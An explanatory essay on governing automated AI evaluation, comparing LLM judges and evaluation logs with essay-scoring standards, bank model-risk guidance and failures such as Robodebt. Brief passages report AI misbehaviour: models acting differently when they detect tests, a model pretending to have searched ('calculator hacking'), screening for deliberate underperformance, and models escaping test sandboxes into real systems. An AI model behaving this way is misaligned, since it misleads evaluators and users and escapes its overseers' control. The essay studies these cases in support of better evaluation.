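# Governing automated AI evaluation at scale: documentation, data governance and ethical review

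## What automated AI evaluation is and what changes with scale

Automated AI evaluation means testing AI systems with software that also marks the answers. A developer, a government institute or an outside firm gives a model a set of questions or tasks (test items), and a program or another AI model scores the results. People still choose the items and scoring rules and decide what to do with the results, but no person directly judges whether each answer is correct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses this same feature to define automated evaluation in its guide *Best Practice*.

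Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, observe that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring method) shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. Regulators also use evaluations. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that governments without well-designed evaluations may rely on incomplete or selectively reported information.

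### Programs, judges and agents

The simplest scorer is a program that applies a fixed rule, such as checking whether the model picked the right option or whether its numerical answer matches the reference. For programming tasks, it runs the model's code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, gives a model real bug reports from public software projects, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle, because they may reject a correct answer in a form their author did not expect.

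Many answers have no reference to match, so string comparison cannot determine, for example, whether a chatbot responded well to a distressed user. In such cases, evaluators use an LLM judge, a second large language model that scores the answer using a written rubric. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) treats code as the ideal default wherever there is a definite outcome to verify, such as whether a file exists, and uses an LLM judge for reasoning and planning that code cannot assess. With a judge, evaluators can run thousands of tests without waiting for human reviewers. However, the judge costs more than code and may score the same answer differently on different runs. It also needs human validation, in which people score a sample themselves and compare their scores with the judge's.

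Agents, AI systems that use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal, can be tested in an evaluation or carry one out. When an agent is being tested, its own account of what it did is poor evidence. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, and the grader should check the database for a reservation. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys agents that act as judges and run their own checks before reaching a verdict, whereas an ordinary judge scores only the material it is given. Anthropic's audit of new models gives the testing agent a larger role. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, an investigator model plays the user, makes up the tool results and rewinds the conversation to try different approaches, while a separate judge model scores the target on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. People wrote the scenarios, of which there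 are about 1,150, and the models work through 2,300 sessions. The audit's result opens the alignment summary in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model).

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a chatbot, how often it will give dangerous advice or mislead its users. The model answers 100,000 test conversations, an LLM judge grades every answer, and staff read 500 of them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) worked at a similar scale in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. They had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 public conversations, and one judge model graded the replies in 19 categories of misbehaviour.

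The developer starts with an objective and must make it measurable. For example, a developer testing for "dangerous advice" must decide whether the term covers a wrong dose given in good faith, or a correct dose given to someone who plans to misuse it. If the definition misses what the developer cares about, the test lacks construct validity (it does not measure what it is said to measure), and careful scoring cannot fix that.

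The developer then needs test items, and could write them, borrow a benchmark or use real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations from ChatGPT, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. One reason to use real conversations is that models can often tell a test from real use and may behave differently when tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every conventional evaluation as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of those simulated this way.

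The run depends on many settings, including the exact model version, the instructions that precede the conversation, the amount of reasoning the model may do, and the tools it can call. The Network recommends small trial runs to catch bugs before the full run. The judge then scores the answers. Williams and colleagues fixed a grading prompt for each category in advance, so that nobody could adjust the measure after seeing the count. At this stage in the imaginary case, staff can compare their own verdicts on the 500 conversations with the judge's.

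An automated evaluation should produce an evaluation log, a full record of the run's inputs, outputs, actions, settings and scores. The Network asks evaluators to keep logs for both the judge and the model under test, and Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the rubric too. The developer's report summarizes the log as a few rates, perhaps 35 misleading answers per 100,000. A release committee reads this report but is unlikely to read the log.

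After release, Williams and colleagues also ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the rates with their forecasts, most of which were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They had forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method. This is still a better test than most forecasts get, but because the same graders produced both figures, any misbehaviour they overlook would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

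### What changes with scale

A hundred human markers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, whereas a single AI judge with one rubric is likely to repeat the same mistake. If 1% of the 100,000 answers are harmful and the judge misses a third of them, always of the same type, the measured rate would be 0.67%, with a sampling error of about 0.05 percentage points either way. Grading another million conversations would reduce the sampling error, but the measured rate would still be about a third too low.

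Grading rules written in code have the same problem. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs the score was 95%, but Anthropic had also switched to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), which accounts for some of the increase. Kirgis and colleagues attribute a 17% underestimate to the overly strict answer ranges. METR, an independent evaluator, found a different fault in its own benchmark. Some tasks told the model to reach a stated score, but the grader gave credit only for exceeding it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than those that ignored them.

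Meanwhile, people read a shrinking share of the output, which in the running example is one conversation in 200. A failure must occur in about 0.6% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 500. With 100,000 conversations, a rate of 0.003% is enough, as Sheahan and Carroll calculate. The staff rely on the judge to catch failures that occur at rates between these two. A failure that occurred ten times in the full set would be absent from the sample of 500 about 95% of the time.

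Staff could instead read only the transcripts the judge flags. *Section 4b*, from the same third-party summary, describes a model that reviewed 1,000 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance and passed 20 to people, who found one possible case. This is a sensible use of their time, but it can only expose false alarms, because any cases the model missed are among the 980 transcripts they didn't read. Flagging can also leave too many transcripts for people to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that when Anthropic searched its records in 2026 for tests in which models had reached the open internet, it scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At a minute each, those would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work, so models did much of the second reading as well. An earlier, narrower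 automated search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a relevant set, and Anthropic found an incident from January 2026 only after the missing transcripts were discovered in August.

Larger evaluations also use more personal data. Writing 100,000 realistic conversations by hand is impractical, so evaluators use real ones, which contain health worries, work documents and other people's names. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users whose settings allowed it, excluded temporary chats and business accounts, and removed identifying details automatically. In other work, OpenAI uses AI judges to search past conversations, again where settings permit, for points where the user's mood turned, and then to reason about whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Each use copies conversations from the original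 database into a test set, the tested model's log and the judge's log, and a deletion request has to reach the original and every copy.

The tested system's abilities also matter, because an agent can change files and send network requests, while a chatbot's bad answer stays in the log. Williams and colleagues point out that if an unreleased model acts on live systems, the harms that the test is supposed to forecast could happen during the test. To avoid this, they had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tried the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. With enough background material, the imitation was so close that a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. Many tests still rely on an isolated environment, and isolation can fail, as it did when Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations, which Anthropic disclosed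 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An escape that happens on average once in 100,000 runs is unlikely in a test of 500 runs but more likely than not in a test of 100,000.

### Documentation, data governance and ethical review

Documentation means a record from which somebody outside the team can work out how a score came about. It needs to include the log and its context as well as the score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists what a reader must know before interpreting a log: the task, the model's settings, and the agent's set-up, tools and prompts. Written accounts can also differ from what happened. Anthropic had to correct its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the card described a grading change that the published runs did not yet include. The error was small, but an outsider who tried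 to reproduce the result would have used the wrong grader, and only somebody with the records of the run could have noticed.

Data governance is the set of rules on who may hold data, for what purpose and for how long. Evaluators need to protect both test items and user records. Test items have to stay out of training data because a model trained on the questions can score higher than its ability warrants, a problem called contamination. One remedy is sequestered data, which a trusted party keeps and never shows to developers. User records need protection for the sake of the people in them. Both kinds of protection can conflict with documentation, since a developer that published its complete logs so that others could check its scores would also reveal the questions and the users' words.

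Ethical review means deciding before a test whether it may go ahead and on what terms. Ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, have long done this for research on people. They are well suited to some AI evaluations, such as uplift studies, which have human participants and measure how much an AI system improves people's performance at a task. CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026), the centre at the US standards agency NIST that tests advanced AI, is taking comments on draft practices for such studies until February 2027. Ethics boards are less suited to the test that uses the 100,000 conversations. The developer recruits nobody and gives nobody a treatment, so a board might reasonably conclude that it has no participants to protect, even though the test contains thousands of people's words. A test of an agent may damage a stranger's computer even if it involves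 no human data.

### The comparison with decisions about people

Institutions have used software to judge people for decades. Automated decision systems, which make or largely determine decisions such as grades, loans and benefits, resemble automated evaluation. In both, one procedure handles many cases, hardly anyone reads individual cases, a fault in the procedure repeats, and people act on the output without seeing how it was produced. The history of these systems is therefore a fair guide to what evaluators should record and check.

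Automated grading and benefits decisions are a less useful guide to how complaints work in AI evaluation. A student can contest a wrong grade and has every reason to, but a model under test has no right of appeal. One of Anthropic's system cards contains a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", but commenting on a result does not give the model a right to have it overturned. The developer can object on the model's behalf and can usually rerun the test, whereas a family cannot undo months without benefits. However, developers have most reason to object when a score is too low. A safety score that is too favourable is more dangerous, and the developer is best placed to notice the error but also benefits from it.

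Catching that mistake matters to people who don't run the evaluation. They include users whose conversations became test items, people who rely on the results, and people who will live with systems that somebody else bought based on a score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Civil rights groups also commented on NIST's draft guidance, as in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). But a tenant or job applicant is unlikely ever to learn that a particular evaluation took place, let alone see its log.

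## Early rules for automated judgement: exam scoring and bank models

Testing companies and banks had to decide how far to trust automated judgement well before anyone used one language model to grade another. Testing companies wanted programs to mark essays, and banks relied on statistical models to decide who got a loan. Exam researchers mostly asked whether the program agreed with human markers, while bank regulators cared more about who checked a model and whether its forecasts came true.

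### How a program scores an essay

Marking essays by hand takes a lot of people. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and each wrote two essays. ETS, the company that runs the test, has to recruit raters, train them on the rubric, certify them and keep monitoring them. ETS lists the ability to judge the quality of an argument and whether its claims are true among the strengths of human raters.

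To build a scoring program, a developer usually collects essays that people have already scored. The program measures features of each essay, such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and length, and the developer fits a statistical model that uses them to predict the human score. The developer also holds back some scored essays to test the predictions. The main evidence that the program works is therefore its agreement with human raters, as *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains. However, agreement doesn't establish construct validity, which means that the scores measure the skill the exam is meant to test. If good essays tend to be long, a program that mostly measures length can agree with the raters quite well, at least until students learn that longer essays score higher.

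*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) treats agreement with human scores as only one of five kinds of evidence. Under the framework, developers should also show that the program suits the purpose of the test, that its scores relate sensibly to independent measures, and that it works across different tasks and versions of the test. The fifth kind of evidence concerns the consequences for test takers, including particular groups of them.

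### The thresholds for agreement

Williamson and colleagues also proposed numerical limits, which testing companies still use widely:

- **Human-machine agreement:** a quadratic weighted kappa (explained below) or a correlation of at least 0.70.
- **Loss against human-human agreement:** the human-machine figure should be less than 0.10 below the figure for two human raters.
- **Difference in average scores:** less than 0.15 standard deviations between machine and human averages overall, with a stricter limit of 0.10 for any subgroup.

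Quadratic weighted kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, and it penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For a scale with K possible scores, the formula is:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human scored i and the machine scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the expected number if the two had scored independently. It equals the number of essays the human scored i times the number the machine scored j, divided by the total number of essays. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

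Suppose a human and a machine both score 100 essays from 0 to 2:

| | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Human: 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Human: 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

They agree exactly on 80 essays and differ by one point on the other 20. The divisor (K − 1)² cancels out, so each one-point difference counts as 1 and each two-point difference counts as 4. The observed disagreement is therefore 20. By chance, 50 essays would differ by one point and 12 by two, so the expected disagreement is 50 + 48 = 98. Kappa is 1 − 20/98, or about 0.80, which passes.

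If the totals and the 80 exact matches stayed the same but ten of the 20 misses were off by two points, the observed disagreement would rise to 50 and kappa would fall to 0.49. That is well below the threshold, though exact agreement would still be 80%. A program that gave every essay a 1 would match the human on half of them and have a kappa of zero.

The 0.70 standard is a rule of thumb. According to Casabianca and colleagues, the reasoning is that a correlation of 0.70 means the machine's scores account for about half of the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49). That is a fairly modest standard for a high-stakes exam.

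Passing can also mislead. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a kappa of 0.86 and a difference in averages of only 0.01, comfortably inside the limits, on which the machine nevertheless predicted poorly by another measure. This measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), compares the machine with the "true score", meaning the average that an answer would get from a great many raters. If M is the machine's score and T the true score, then:

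PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / (variance of T)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the machine does no better than giving everyone the average score. The item scored 0.25. Unlike kappa, PRMSE does not fall merely because the human raters are inconsistent. But estimating it requires at least two human scores for each answer in a sample, and the field has no accepted pass mark.

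Inconsistent raters are a problem for kappa. On the item that Casabianca and colleagues studied most closely, in which students described a picture, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.823, while the estimated correlation between the machine's score and the true score was 0.993. Most of the machine's disagreements with any single rater therefore probably came from noise in the rater's scores.

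The subgroup limit catches errors that cancel out in the average. If a program marks a fifth of students 0.20 standard deviations too low and everyone else 0.05 too high, the overall difference is zero, but the first group's difference is twice the limit. The check treats the human score as correct, so it can't detect prejudice the program learned from the raters.

Three US professional associations in education, psychology and measurement jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which include documentation rules for automated scoring. Under these rules, developers who use an algorithm to score complex answers should document what answers look like at each score level, and the theory and evidence that justify the algorithm. The organisation responsible for scoring should document how accurate the algorithm is and how scoring quality is controlled,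 and should record and correct any systematic error it finds. Describing each score level is especially useful to outsiders, who might otherwise know that a machine and a human rater both gave a 2 but not what a 2 means.

### How Texas sends doubtful answers to people

Texas uses a program called ASE, made by Cambium Assessment, to score written answers in its state school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how ASE worked in the April 2024 reading and language arts tests, which had 16 short-answer questions and eight essays.

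ASE scored every answer, but a person's score replaced ASE's in three situations. The system sent people about 10% of answers at random, along with those that had unusual features, such as unfamiliar vocabulary, and those on which ASE's confidence was in the lowest 10%. People scored these answers without seeing ASE's score, and second raters scored some of them to measure how well people agreed. Essays of fewer than nine words got an automatic zero, and nobody read them.

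Cambium first trained ASE on answers from earlier years. After people had scored part of the random sample from the 2024 tests, the company retrained ASE on those scores, holding back about 15% of them for checking, and rescored every answer. It retrained the program because students' writing and raters' habits can differ from year to year. Answers that either version flagged as doubtful went to people, which is one reason people scored about 28% of the 9.69 million answers rather than the planned 25%.

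The program did badly on the answers it was unsure about, which suggests that the confidence measure picks out the right answers to forward. The random sample can catch errors the program makes with confidence, which a system that forwarded only doubtful answers would miss. On that sample, all 24 questions met the state's criteria.

A second reading is possible in Texas because there is an essay to read, unlike in England in 2020, when an algorithm set A-level grades after the government cancelled the exams. But the wording of the Texas report suggests that Cambium's own staff wrote it. If so, the figures may still be right, but the company that built the program also assessed it, which US bank regulators advised against in 2011.

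### SR 11-7 and independent validation

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks how to manage the risks of their models. Bankers know the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), as SR 11-7. Most of the detail is in its attachment, the two agencies' *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

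The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative or depend on expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. An LLM judge that reads a conversation and returns a score from 1 to 5 would arguably qualify, although the regulators did not have such systems in mind in 2011.

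In their account, model risk arises mainly because a model contains errors or because somebody uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. In AI evaluation, for example, a company might misuse a coding test by choosing a customer-service chatbot based on its score.

The main safeguard is "effective challenge": critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The regulators thought these people needed the right incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator whose bonus depends on a product launch has a reason to overlook problems, and a validator has too little influence if management can ignore their findings.

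Validation checks that a model performs as expected for its intended use. Generally, the people who validate a model should not have developed it, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. The regulators did not require an outside firm or a separate department. They wanted to judge independence by results, such as which problems the validators found and what management did about them. If the validators found significant deficiencies, the bank should resolve them before using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints.

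A full validation had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** validators review the design, the assumptions and the data, and test how much the output moves when an input changes slightly.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** the bank checks that the model still works as customers and markets change, and compares it with alternative models.
- **Outcomes analysis:** the bank compares forecasts with what happened.

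Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that covers a period whose data the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose a model forecasts that a trading desk will lose more than $10 million on 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, that should happen two or three times. If it happens ten times, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the bank should look for a fault.

Monitoring also included overrides, the cases in which staff ignore, alter or reverse the model's output. Banks were to record the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. If staff override a model often, or their overrides usually improve on it, the model probably needs revision. This evidence takes little extra work to collect, since the experts are making these judgements anyway.

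The regulators warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage, and may conclude that a model is safe because its results look good. The same applies to an AI developer whose model receives a flattering safety score.

Each bank was also to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, with one party responsible for maintaining it. Each entry should cover the model's purpose, restrictions on its use, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the model should remain valid. Documentation had to be detailed enough for somebody unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operated, its limitations and its key assumptions. The regulators recognised that developers who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, and told banks to give them incentives to do so.

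These duties also applied to models that banks bought. Banks were expected to ask the vendor for test results and evidence of how it had developed the model, then validate their own use of it. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could still vary the inputs, compare the outputs with those of other models, and track the results on its own customers.

### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new letter keeps effective challenge, the three parts of validation and the advice on vendors, but it is shorter and softer.

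| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies the listed theories | Only "complex" methods; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
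| Independence | Validators generally have no stake in the result | Quality depends on rigour, not on organisational structure |
| Inventory | Banks should maintain one, with suggested contents | "Common industry practice" |
| Documentation | An outsider should be able to understand the model | "Adequate documentation helps" |

The 2026 text also states that supervisors will not criticise banks for failing to comply with it, although regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. Its advice on monitoring no longer mentions overrides. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, if the bank tells the people concerned and considers limits or closer monitoring.

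Parts of the revision are reasonable. A small bank with a few simple models gains little from a full annual validation, and the OCC (2025) had already told community banks that its guidance did not require one. The new wording on independence is also a smaller change than it looks, because the 2011 guidance also put more weight on results than on organisational structure. Dropping the documentation standard seems harder to defend, because validators can't challenge a model they don't understand. The agencies attributed the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, but cited no figures on how many errors validation had caught or missed.

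A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", while older kinds of AI remain covered. Banks are to rely on their general risk management for whatever the guidance leaves out. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), objected that this left bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. In the OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

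By June, meanwhile, supervisors had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean what US law calls artificial intelligence, not machines that outperform humans.

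In its supervisory framework, the OCC (2026) advises examiners to focus on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework has 16 components, including testing, documentation, data governance and independent challenge. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), data governance may cover the new data that a system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs, and monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. The law firm also points out that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. A bank that uses a language model to grade another model's output therefore has a list of things an examiner might ask about but no specific rule on how to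 validate the grader.

### Applying these rules to AI output

AI evaluators can copy the double-marked sample from exams almost directly. If two people read each of the 500 conversations in the earlier example without seeing the judge's score, the developer can check whether the judge disagrees with people more often than they disagree with each other. Texas's combination of random and doubtful cases would work here too. The developer should report kappa as well as simple agreement. If 1% of the answers are harmful, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 99% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

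The thresholds are harder to apply to AI evaluation. Texas had about 400,000 answers to each question, so Cambium could train and check its program on every question separately. Anthropic's behavioural audit has only about two sessions per scenario, too few to calculate a useful kappa. Evaluators therefore have to pool scenarios that may have little in common, and the pooled kappa can be good even if the judge usually gets one type of scenario wrong.

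Exams also depend on a stable scale, so that a 3 this year means the same as a 3 last year. This is difficult even for testing companies. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* warns that scores may become less comparable over time as scoring programs improve, a possibility that simulation studies support. AI developers may change the judge, the rubric and the test items between models. If a new model scores 85 with a new judge and the old model scored 80 with the old one, the developer needs to rescore the old model's answers with the new judge before claiming an improvement, so it needs to have kept those answers.

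The bank rules on inventories and overrides need little adaptation. A developer could list every judge it uses, with the version, rubric, permitted uses and date of last validation, and record each case in which staff overrule a verdict. Independent validation is harder to adapt. The 2011 guidance allows validators to be employees, but they need the authority to delay a release that their employer wants, and their pay must not depend on that release.

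Outcomes analysis transfers least well to AI evaluation. A lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, though not whether the applicants it refused would have. A developer may never find out whether a chatbot's answer led somebody to take the wrong dose. Comparing forecasts with real traffic, as OpenAI's researchers did, is only a partial substitute, because the same graders score both. For models that a bank can't back-test, the 2011 guidance advises paying more attention to their limitations and making sure that senior management knows about those limitations before relying on the results.

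The bank rules also assume that an institution bears the losses from its own mistakes. The regulators argued in 2011 that a bank should assess its models objectively because the bank as a whole ultimately bears the risk, and the 2026 text defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. A bank therefore has good reason to check whether a model approves people who won't repay, but much less reason to check whether it wrongly refuses people who would. Similarly, an AI developer whose automated judge overlooks dangerous answers may lose nothing for some time, because its users bear most of the harm.

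## Failures in benefits and exam grading, 2013 to 2023

A benefits agency may have even less reason than a bank to notice when its software accuses the wrong people, because the agency collects the money and the claimant has to show that the debt doesn't exist. Between 2012 and 2019, agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands used automated systems in campaigns that produced false accusations or unlawful debts on a large scale. In England in 2020, a statistical model lowered more than 250,000 of the exam grades teachers had proposed.

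### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, and one of its goals was more accurate data, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS handled taxes and payments, and it also decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) described innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

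In May 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. If that rate held for all 28,000, about 13,000 findings were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review published in December 2016 had found an error rate of 93% in cases that the computer system had decided. The two rates probably describe different groups of cases. Both cover only people whom the agency had accused, so neither measures how often MiDAS missed real fraud.

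In autumn 2015 the agency promised that employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings. This suggests that nobody had done so routinely for the first two years, and that the missing safeguard was human review before an accusation went out. Michigan did audit the agency, and published at least five critical audits between 2011 and January 2017. In 2016, about a year after FOX 17 began reporting on individual cases, state auditors concluded that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

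### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and tried to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The amount of benefit often depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which claimants reported themselves. The tax office's records covered longer periods. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy explained how the system bridged the gap. It spread the income in the tax record evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported:

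assumed fortnightly income = income in the tax record ÷ number of fortnights

If the assumed income was higher, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who didn't provide enough information received a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, the first A$150 of earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. (The real rates were different.) Her income for the year is A$26,000, which the system divides by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight.

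| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Assumed income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | None claimed | A$125 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,525, although she owes nothing. Her tax record is correct, so checking it for mistakes would not have helped. Somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same annual total, and telling the two apart required payslips or bank statements. The royal commission that later investigated Robodebt said the agency could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the claimant had confirmed (quoted in Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*). In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of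 income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert witness to the commission noted that students were particularly exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These debts lacked a proper legal basis, but their amounts were not necessarily wrong, because some people with steady earnings may have been overpaid. The court declared the decisions invalid where officials relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person's income was constant.

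Lawyers warned the Department of Social Services in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The royal commission found no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. That department asked for legal advice three times in 2015 but never asked directly whether averaging was lawful, as SBS reported from the hearings. Later, a tribunal that heard claimants' appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach said that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017, yet the scheme continued for another two and a half years. Unlike the data check, legal review did take place, but officials kept it to themselves or ignored it.

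The scheme ended in the same month that claimants filed a class action. During the case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for the debts. In 2021, Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence, which allowed the claimants to add a claim of misfeasance in public office (knowingly or recklessly exceeding official powers). The written record had not stopped the scheme, but it greatly increased the victims' compensation, with the court approving another A$475 million in June 2026.

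The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them about automation. It recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, offer a clear route to review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Other recommendations concern how officials handle and report legal problems. Proposals for new policies should include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law, and officials should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. Senior officials should be told about tribunal decisions that raise significant legal problems.

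### England's A-level grades in 2020

When the government cancelled exams in March 2020, it asked Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to keep results broadly in line with earlier years. Many English students take A levels at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Without adjustment, the proposed grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top A level grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%.

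Ofqual's model predicted the distribution of grades for each subject at each school from the school's past results, adjusting for differences in how well that year's students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the grades in order of students' rank. If the model predicted that 10% of a class of 20 would get an A*, the two highest-ranked students got one. The third could not, even if they were just as good as an A* student at another school.

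This approach doesn't work for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for those and blended the two methods for somewhat larger ones. The exception favoured subjects with small classes. About 72% of schools teaching Latin had such small cohorts, compared with 9% for mathematics. The share of students with an A or A* was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin and 0.4 points above it in mathematics.

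The model lowered 35.6% of the teachers' 718,276 A-level grades by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, about 281,000 reductions in total. It raised 2.2%. These percentages are not error rates, because nobody knows what the students would have got in the exams. Ofqual's best evidence on accuracy came from 2019 data, on which the model placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. An error of one grade could still lose a student a university place that required an A.

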